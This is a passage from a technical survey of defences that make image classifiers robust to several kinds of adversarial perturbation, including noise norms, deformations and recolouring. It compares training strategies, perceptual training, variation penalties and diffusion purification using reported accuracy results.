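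High union accuracy gave little protection against both changes at once. On CIFAR-10, the max-trained network's union accuracy was 49.86%, but its accuracy against both changes together was 14.25%. Random choice in training more than doubled accuracy against the combined changes and reduced union accuracy by less than a percentage point.

Oddly, training only on the combined attack was less effective against that same attack than alternating between attacks at random. Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternating keeps the network from concentrating too much on one kind of change. The combined examples may also be so hard that the network learns too little from them. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on them scored only 39.84% under noise alone, compared with 49.45% for the network trained on the random choice. With the two lighter penalties on MNIST, however, training on the combined attack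 worked slightly better than alternating.

All the accuracies in the "both at once" columns are upper bounds. The attack first finds the rotation that does the most harm without noise, then adds noise only to that version. Another rotation might be harmless by itself but leave the picture easier to attack with noise. The measured accuracy also depends on the strength of the noise attack. With ordinary PGD, it would have been 75.38% instead of 61.74% for the MNIST network trained on the random choice.

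Rowe and colleagues also mention earlier work by Tsai and colleagues, who extended adversarial training to combinations of semantic changes. Semantic changes, such as a shift in colour, alter a picture's appearance but not what it shows.

### Choosing the norm at every step

Max training runs a separate attack for each norm and compares only the final results. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, make the choice at every step of a single attack, which they call multi steepest descent:

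1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current perturbation.
2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest for its size, and return to that norm's perturbation set if the step has left it.
3. Compute the loss at each of the resulting candidates, keep the candidate with the highest loss, and repeat.

If the candidates for $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ have losses of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.1, the attack continues from the $\ell_2$ candidate, but the next step may use another norm. The result lies inside at least one of the three sets, so the attack searches their union better but is not a combined attack in the sense of Tramèr and Boneh. All the candidates share one gradient, while max training computes separate gradients for each norm.

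Maini and colleagues trained networks on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ noise, but not on deformations or rotations. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, their networks reached 47.0% union accuracy, compared with 40.6% for the better of the two simple strategies. On MNIST, they reached 58.4%, compared with 42.1%. However, Tramèr and Boneh's max-trained network had reached 52.4% with the same MNIST budgets, so the improvement on MNIST may be closer to 6 points than 16.

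It isn't obvious how to add deformations to this method. The three norms all limit the numbers added to the pixel values, so the attack can switch between norms at any step. A deforming field is a list of arrows, and no simple formula gives the deformation nearest to a given pattern of noise. Max and avg training avoid this difficulty because they run each attack separately.

Researchers are still improving defences against several kinds of noise. *S2O* (2026) adds a penalty based on second-order statistics of the network's weights and reports the highest union accuracy to date for $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise on CIFAR-10, at two sets of budgets. The evaluation used AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks that needs no tuning. This is a strong test by the field's standards, but it covers only noise.

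### Adding an attack to a trained network

A developer who learns of a new attack may not want to retrain a network from scratch. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) study networks trained first on one attack and then briefly on others as they appear. The attacks include stAdv, noise, recolouring and the eight main attacks of a newer version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

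In these experiments, the first phase takes 100 passes through the training data and each later phase takes 10. If all attacks take equally long, training from scratch on two attacks with the max strategy takes as long as 200 passes with one attack. Updating an existing network with one attack per batch takes as long as 10 passes.

If the short second phase uses only the new attack, the network can lose its robustness to the first. Croce and Hein (2022) developed a method for $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ noise that continues to use both, and Dai and colleagues extend it to other attacks. For each batch, the method draws one attack at random, with a probability proportional to the network's recent average loss under that attack. If the average loss is 1.5 for noise and 0.5 for deformations, the next batch has a 75% chance of using noise. Training therefore concentrates on the attacks the network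 currently handles worst, without running every attack on every picture.

Dai and colleagues add a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's scores $h$:

$$L\big(h(x'),\, y\big) + \lambda \max_{x'' \in C(x)} \|h(x'') - h(x)\|_2,$$

where $x'$ is the attacked picture and $C(x)$ is the set of versions that the attacker may produce. They prove that the difference between a network's average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances that the two attacks can move the scores, plus a term for the limited sample. If neither attack can move the scores far, the network can't do well against one and badly against the other. However, a network that gives every picture the same scores also meets this condition, so the penalty has to be light enough to leave the network accurate.

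Adding the penalty to the procedure raised union accuracy under $\ell_2$ noise, stAdv and recolouring by 5.48%. Researchers have measured few other gains in union accuracy with a deformation attack that moves each pixel separately.

The order of the attacks may also matter. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) considers 21 attacks, including noise and semantic attacks. The researchers took a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise, trained it for three more passes on one attack at a time, and measured how its accuracy changed under all of them. Training on noise improved resistance to most semantic attacks, while training on most semantic attacks tended to reduce resistance to noise. Part of this asymmetry could come from the starting point, since a network already trained on noise has little room to improve its resistance to noise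 and a lot of room to get worse.

### Separate paths for different attacks

*TaFD* (Xie, He and Fang, 2026) gives a geometric reason why one set of weights has trouble with dissimilar attacks. To tell two classes apart, a network's score must change at some minimum rate in the direction $u$ that separates them. The gradient that achieves this with the least sensitivity to noise points along $u$. If the network must also ignore changes of colour, its gradient must be at right angles to all of them. When $u$ is itself partly a change of colour, the gradient has to be longer to produce the same rate of change along $u$, which makes the network more sensitive to noise.

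In the $\ell_2$ norm, if $u$ makes an angle of 30° with the colour changes, the gradient must be at least twice as long, so a little noise does at least twice as much damage. Xie and colleagues expect the framework to cover other changes, such as deformations, but leave the formal extension to future work. The argument also assumes that the classifier is completely insensitive to colour, which is more than a defence with a limited budget requires.

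Their remedy, threat-aware frequency decoupling, gives different attacks different weights:

1. A small classifier examines the attacked picture and estimates which of six groups of attacks it belongs to. During training, the system forms these groups from the attacks' spatial frequencies. Pixel noise mostly adds fine detail, for example, while recolouring changes large areas evenly.
2. At several layers, the network splits its features into frequency bands.
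3. It sends the features through the weights reserved for the estimated group, alongside a path that all pictures share.

One experiment used $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ noise, a colour attack, stAdv and GPGD, which searches among realistic variations of a picture. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracies in percent for a ResNet-34 trained on all five attacks. MNG and RAMP are earlier methods for training on several attacks. Xie and colleagues report the average but not the union accuracy, so the last column gives the lowest of the five accuracies, which the union accuracy can't exceed.

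| Method | Clean | ℓ∞ noise | ℓ2 noise | Colour | stAdv | GPGD | Average | Union, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avg | 92.1 | 19.5 | 50.7 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 69.0 | 47.9 | 19.5 |
| MNG | 82.8 | 39.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 20.4 | 51.1 | 44.9 | 20.4 |
| RAMP | 94.0 | 19.6 | 41.6 | 42.8 | 36.4 | 60.3 | 40.1 | 19.6 |
| *TaFD* | 93.5 | 33.3 | 51.0 | 67.5 | 41.1 | 75.3 | 53.6 | 33.3 |

The new method has the highest average, but an attacker who can choose among the five attacks would fool the network on at least two thirds of all pictures. Against stAdv, the method is only half a point better than plain avg training. Its advantage against stAdv was much larger on a second network design, MobileViT, where it reached 38.4% accuracy and avg training reached 19.4%. However, the avg-trained MobileViT was also much less accurate on clean pictures, at 77.0% compared with 90.2% for the new method.

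The separate weights seem to matter more than the split into frequency bands. In a test on CIFAR-100 with noise and colour attacks, average accuracy was 26.0% when all pictures took the same path, 29.4% with separate paths but no frequency split, and 31.9% with both.

The deformation results may be too high, because Xie and colleagues strengthened only the two noise attacks for the final test, from 10 steps to 100. stAdv kept its training settings, so the test could miss deformations that a longer search would find. Xie and colleagues also tested attacks designed to send a picture down the wrong path. On CIFAR-100, with noise and colour attacks, these often misled the small classifier but were no better at changing the network's final label.

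That experiment didn't combine different kinds of change in one picture. If an attacker both deforms a picture and adds noise, the system still assigns the picture to a single group, and the weights for that group may have had little training on the other kind of change. The same problem defeats the simple rule that looks for black edges, and testing a combined attack would show whether the more elaborate system avoids it.

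## Can a defence cover attacks that were not used in training?

Max and avg training require the developer to list attacks before knowing what an attacker will do. Researchers have tried to protect networks against attacks missing from the list by training on a much wider perturbation set, penalising networks whose outputs change too easily, cleaning each image before classification, and updating the network when a new attack appears.

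### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw and colleagues train on a perturbation set defined by LPIPS, the distance between two pictures' lists of normalised layer outputs, $\phi$. An attacker may produce any picture $\tilde{x}$ with

$$\|\phi(\tilde{x}) - \phi(x)\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

A single LPIPS budget can cover noise, deformations and recolouring. A pixel norm would need a huge budget to do the same, and a network trained with that budget would perform badly.

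The Lagrangian perceptual attack, LPA, searches this set by maximising

$$\max_{i\neq y}\big(F_i(\tilde{x}) - F_y(\tilde{x})\big) - \lambda \max\big(0,\ \|\phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)\|_2 - \varepsilon\big).$$

The first part is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label. The second is a penalty that applies only when the picture's distance exceeds the budget. If the budget is 0.5 and the distance is 0.7, the penalty is 0.002 with $\lambda = 0.01$ and 20 with $\lambda = 100$. LPA starts with $\lambda = 0.01$ and multiplies it by ten whenever a round of the search ends outside the budget. After five rounds, it moves any picture still outside the budget back to the limit.

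Five rounds per picture would make training too slow, so the training loop uses a faster version:

1. Find the pictures in the batch that the network already classifies correctly.
2. Run one round of the attack on each of them, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 along the way and skipping the final move back inside the budget.
3. Update the weights using the correct labels, and continue with the next batch.

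The distance can be computed with either the network being trained or a separate, fixed AlexNet. The table compares the accuracy, in percent, of both versions and other defences. The union covers $\ell_\infty$ noise, $\ell_2$ noise, stAdv and recolouring, and on ImageNet-100 it also includes changes to the image's compressed JPEG form.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | stAdv | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
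| ImageNet-100 | ℓ2 noise | 75.3 | 22.8 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-100 | All five attacks, one at random each time | 78.6 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, own network | 72.6 | 51.3 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | Perceptual, AlexNet | 75.7 | 39.0 | 25.5 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 noise | 85.0 | 7.8 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | All four attacks, max | 84.0 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, own network | 82.4 | 46.4 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
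| CIFAR-10 | Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6 | 64.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Laidlaw and colleagues write that perceptual training, which uses none of the five attacks, gives more than twice the union accuracy of the next best model (32.5% versus 12.3% on ImageNet-100). An attacker who can choose among the five attacks still fools the network on more than half of the pictures it had classified correctly, and the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures is 16.5 points below that of an undefended network. Training took about five days on four graphics processors.

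The comparison on ImageNet-100 was also fairly easy to win because it left out max and avg training on all five attacks, which would have taken too much compute. Laidlaw and colleagues did run both on CIFAR-10, where the best perceptual network beat max training by only 6.4 points in union accuracy and had 12.4 points less clean accuracy. The version that used its own network was level with max training. This is still a good result, since max training used all four test attacks and took four times as long.

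Against stAdv alone, perceptual training protects much better than noise training does. On ImageNet-100, it achieved 79% of the gain from training on stAdv itself, compared with 7% for $\ell_\infty$ noise and 35% for $\ell_2$ noise. On CIFAR-10, the AlexNet version beat the network trained on stAdv by 64.5% to 53.9%. Its wider budget probably explains this, since a network trained on stAdv with twice the usual budget reached 76.1%.

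stAdv was absent from the training, but much of its perturbation set probably wasn't. Laidlaw and colleagues found that nearly all pictures vulnerable to $\ell_2$ noise or stAdv were also vulnerable to LPA. So perceptual training seems to work mainly by covering these attacks in advance, and the results say less about attacks that lie outside its set. A sticker on a road sign, for example, is easy to see and can be far from the original in LPIPS.

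The size of the set strongly affects robustness. With the AlexNet version on CIFAR-10, reducing the budget from 1 to 0.7 lowered accuracy under stAdv from 64.5% to 33.2% and raised clean accuracy from 71.6% to 80.0%. Skipping the correction in step 2 has a similarly large effect. When Laidlaw and colleagues moved every training example back inside the budget, the own-network version's accuracy fell from 46.4% to 17.9% under stAdv, and its union accuracy from 21.9% to 5.8%. They attribute the difference to the examples outside the budget, which make the effective budget larger than the stated one.

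The defence is weakest against LPA, which reduced the best network's accuracy to 2.4% on ImageNet-100 and 9.8% on CIFAR-10, although the networks had trained on a version of the same attack. Part of the reason on ImageNet-100 is that the test used AlexNet to measure distance, whereas the network had learned to resist changes that were small when measured with its own layers. When LPA used those layers to measure distance, the network kept 39.6% accuracy. Laidlaw and colleagues considered the distance budgets in the two tests roughly equivalent.

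### Variation regularisation

A network might resist an unknown attack if nothing the attacker does can move its internal description of the picture very far. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, turn this into a bound. They call the perturbation set used in training $S$ and assume that the real attacker has a larger set $T$, which contains all of $S$. The variation of a description $h$ over a set $N$ is the greatest distance between the descriptions of two allowed versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

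$$V(h,N) = \mathbb{E}\,\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)} \|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2 .$$

If $L_S$ and $L_T$ are the average worst-case losses over the two sets, then

$$L_T - L_S \le \rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T),$$

where $\sigma$ limits how much the layers after $h$ can stretch a difference, and $\rho$ limits how fast the loss can rise as the scores change. The proof idea is short. The worst picture in $T$ and the worst picture in $S$ both lie in $T$, so their descriptions differ by at most the variation over $T$. The remaining layers and the loss can magnify that difference by at most $\rho\sigma$.

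The developer doesn't know $T$ and can only reduce the variation over $S$. This helps if a small variation over $S$ guarantees a small one over $T$. For example, if the variation over $T$ is never more than three times that over $S$, reducing the variation over $S$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers the limit on $V(h,T)$ from 0.6 to 0.3. Dai and colleagues prove that such a link exists for certain linear descriptions and $\ell_p$ noise. They also looked for it in 315 saved versions of their networks for each kind of training noise, and in every case a straight line of modest slope bounded the variation over the larger set. But both sets in those measurements contained only noise.

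The link can fail for deformations. In noise-trained MNIST networks, the threshold filters' output does not vary when noise raises a black pixel by up to 0.3. A deformation that moves ink halfway into the pixel raises it to 0.5, and the filters respond. Further reducing the variation under noise would not prevent this.

In practice, the method adds a penalty to the loss of ordinary adversarial training, equal to the variation over $S$ times a weight. The table shows the percentage accuracy of ResNet-18 networks trained without and with this penalty. In the stAdv column, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under both stAdv and the noise used in training. In the last column, the network must also classify it correctly under recolouring and stronger noise. ImageNette is a ten-class part of ImageNet.

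| Dataset | Training noise | Clean | stAdv | All attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 | 88.5 → 85.2 | 0.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 11.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞ | 82.8 → 72.9 | 4.4 → 18.6 | 2.5 → 12.6 |
| ImageNette | ℓ2 | 88.9 → 85.2 | 1.3 → 18.0 | 0.0 → 6.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2 | 60.9 → 51.5 | 1.8 → 5.1 | 0.4 → 3.1 |

The gain of almost 34 points in the top row is the largest Dai and colleagues observed. On CIFAR-100, the penalty reduced clean accuracy by more than it raised accuracy under stAdv. Dai and colleagues concede that the bound can be too loose to predict the loss under an unforeseen attack, and that nobody has shown the link exists for neural networks in general.

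The penalty is most useful when combined with perceptual training. With a small LPIPS budget of 0.5, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under stAdv from 5.8% to 44.9% and union accuracy from 2.1% to 24.9%, while clean accuracy fell by only 1.5 points, to 85.1%. Laidlaw and colleagues' AlexNet version needed a budget of 1 to reach a union accuracy of 27.8%, and its clean accuracy at that budget was 71.6%. The penalty therefore gives most of the same protection with much less loss of clean accuracy. At a budget of 1, it added just one point of union accuracy but raised accuracy under LPA from 9.8% to 30.8%.

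### Cleaning the picture first

Purification leaves the classifier alone and tries to remove the attack from the picture. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, do this with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step. Their method, DiffPure, first mixes the attacked picture $x_a$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon .$$

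The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The defence needs no adversarial training, and a developer can add it to an existing classifier.

The time $t^*$ sets the amount of noise through $\alpha$, and this amount has to be a compromise. Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked pictures get steadily closer as noise increases, whatever the attack was. But too much noise erases the object, and the diffusion model may then generate a different one.

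The theorem of Nie and colleagues doesn't give the rate at which the two distributions approach each other, and for deformations it could be slow. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.32. Pixel noise of 8/255 shrinks to 0.03, about a tenth of that, so the random noise mostly hides it. When a deformation changes an edge pixel by 0.75, that change shrinks only to 0.71, more than twice the standard deviation. Nie and colleagues also bound the distance between the cleaned picture and the original, but the bound includes the full $\ell_2$ size of the attack, which is large for many deformations.

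A smoothly bent digit looks like ordinary handwriting, and nothing in a diffusion model's training would make it straighten the strokes. But ADef's deformations stop just past the decision boundary, so redrawing the edges slightly may restore the correct label. Xiao and colleagues found that a plain averaging filter did this for about half of stAdv's examples, but this no longer held when they attacked the filter and the network together.

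Attacking DiffPure and its classifier together is difficult because the gradient has to pass back through every denoising step, and storing all of them takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation. In such tests they report robust accuracies up to 7.68 points above those of adversarial training under $\ell_\infty$ noise, and up to 36 points above under attacks that the adversarially trained networks hadn't seen.

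Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, suspected that the adjoint method gave the attacker poor gradients, because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. To build their attack, they replaced the long denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and computed the gradient directly through that. They then tested the attack on the full defence. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ noise with a budget of 8/255. GDMP is a variant of purification that guides the restoration of the picture, and BPDA is an attack that computes gradients using a simple approximation of the defence.

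| Defence | Earlier attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | PGD with the adjoint method | 74.38% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | BPDA | 75.59% | 24.06% |

The choice between two respected attacks also changed the result. With the better gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60% under AutoAttack but 46.84% under PGD, which averaged its gradient over the defence's randomness. AutoAttack, the standard test for adversarially trained networks, therefore overestimated DiffPure's robustness. At 46.84%, DiffPure no longer does better than adversarial training. A network of the same design that Dai and colleagues trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise in 2022 scored 49.86% under the same budget, although they tested it with AutoAttack.

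These results make the 36-point advantage hard to trust, because attacks not used in training also need accurate gradients. The results are for noise, though, so they don't measure how well purification resists deformations.

Later work has improved both diffusion purification and the attacks against it. *Purify++* (2023) uses a better diffusion model and controls the randomness, and reports the best purification results of its time on several benchmarks. *DiffAttack* (2023) is designed to attack diffusion purification, whose long chain of steps can make gradients vanish or explode. *Random Sampling for Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification* (2024) notes that guided variants like GDMP still lack basic recommendations for testing, although guidance has become the main focus of research.

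### Updating a deployed network

A developer could also accept that some attacks will get through and try to recover quickly. Dai and colleagues describe this goal in their 2025 work on continual robust training. For a limited time after a new attack appears, the network may perform worse, but its original training must still give it some protection. A short update must then make it resist every known attack well.

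Both stages can include the penalty on how far an attack moves the scores. The table shows results for a CIFAR-10 network trained first against $\ell_2$ noise, then against stAdv, $\ell_\infty$ noise and recolouring, in that order. Each update also trains on the earlier attacks. The figures are percentages, and the union always covers all four attacks, including those not yet used in training.

| Latest attack learned | stAdv, no penalty | stAdv, penalty | Union, no penalty | Union, penalty |
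|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 noise | 2.1 | 48.2 | 1.2 | 31.3 |
| stAdv | 54.3 | 65.1 | 13.8 | 15.3 |
| ℓ∞ noise | 48.1 | 61.6 | 28.6 | 35.5 |
| Recolouring | 44.8 | 58.5 | 29.4 | 34.9 |

The network in the top row was never trained on deformations, but with the penalty it withstood stAdv on almost half of all pictures. This result depends strongly on the setting. In another experiment with half the penalty weight, the figure was 17.4%, at nearly the same clean accuracy.

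The later rows are less encouraging. Training on stAdv halved the penalised network's union accuracy, because its accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ noise, which it hadn't yet been trained on, dropped from 34.0% to 15.4%. After all three updates, its union accuracy was only 3.7 points higher than before the first. The updates clearly help the network without the penalty, but most of the penalised network's protection came from its original training. Without continued training on earlier attacks, the network loses accuracy under them. When the unpenalised network was trained on $\ell_\infty$ noise alone, its accuracy under stAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%.

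Updating a trained network is much faster than training a new one. The original training took 17.2 hours, and each update took about 3. Max training from scratch on all four attacks took 61.1 hours and reached a slightly higher union accuracy, 37.4%. Training from scratch also outperformed the updates on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general.

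A network trained only on noise reached a union accuracy of 31.3%, the highest in these experiments for a network that hadn't seen the other attacks. This doesn't show progress over the 28.8% that perceptual training with the variation penalty reached in 2022, because the $\ell_2$ budget in the 2025 test was half as large.

### What a list of unseen attacks can show

Testing a defence on five "unseen" attacks shows only how it performs on those five. The attacks may also be unseen only in the sense that they were not used in training, because anyone designing a defence today knows that reviewers will test it on stAdv and recolouring, and can choose the penalty weight or the budget that does best on them.

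Dai and colleagues' longest list of attacks, from 2025, shows how much results can depend on which attacks are chosen. It has twelve attacks, including the eight main ones from the newer version of ImageNet-UA. The table gives accuracies in percent for CIFAR-10 networks trained only on $\ell_\infty$ noise. One network was trained with the usual penalty on attacked pictures, and another with a penalty that takes less compute and measures how far random noise moves the scores.

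| Penalty | Clean | stAdv | Elastic | Average of twelve | Union of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5 | 6.3 | 51.0 | 48.7 | 1.3 |
| On attacked pictures | 83.2 | 19.5 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 5.5 |
| On random noise | 78.0 | 42.3 | 49.2 | 51.6 | 8.4 |

The random-noise penalty makes accuracy against stAdv almost seven times as high, but it has no benefit against Elastic, which also moves pixels. Perhaps the penalty helps only against the less smooth fields that stAdv can produce. Or perhaps it flattens the scores so much that stAdv's gradient search gets stuck, in which case some of the gain isn't real robustness. The results in the table aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and reporting only one of the two attacks would have hidden the problem.

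The highest union accuracy that any noise-trained network in this comparison reached is 8.4%, so an attacker who could try all twelve attacks would fool even the best of these networks on more than 90% of pictures. The average of 51.6% makes robustness look much higher.

I think such tests still have value despite the objection. Low accuracies are conclusive, because successful attacks show that these defences fall far short of general robustness even if the list of attacks is incomplete. High accuracies are weaker evidence, but they count for more when the attacks are varied and the researchers fixed the defence before choosing the attacks. A network that withstands noise, bending, recolouring and artificial snow is more likely to withstand the next attack than one that withstands only noise. Nobody can quantify that likelihood, because attackers don't choose their methods at random. A certificate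 would prove robustness, but only for a perturbation set that someone has specified.

Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, provide a different kind of evidence. Lee and Kim studied how DiffPure's gradients worked, and testing it with more ready-made attacks might never have revealed what they found. The corresponding tests for deformations would attack the penalised networks with a gradient-free search over deforming fields, and attack DiffPure with a version of stAdv that computes its gradient through the whole purification process.
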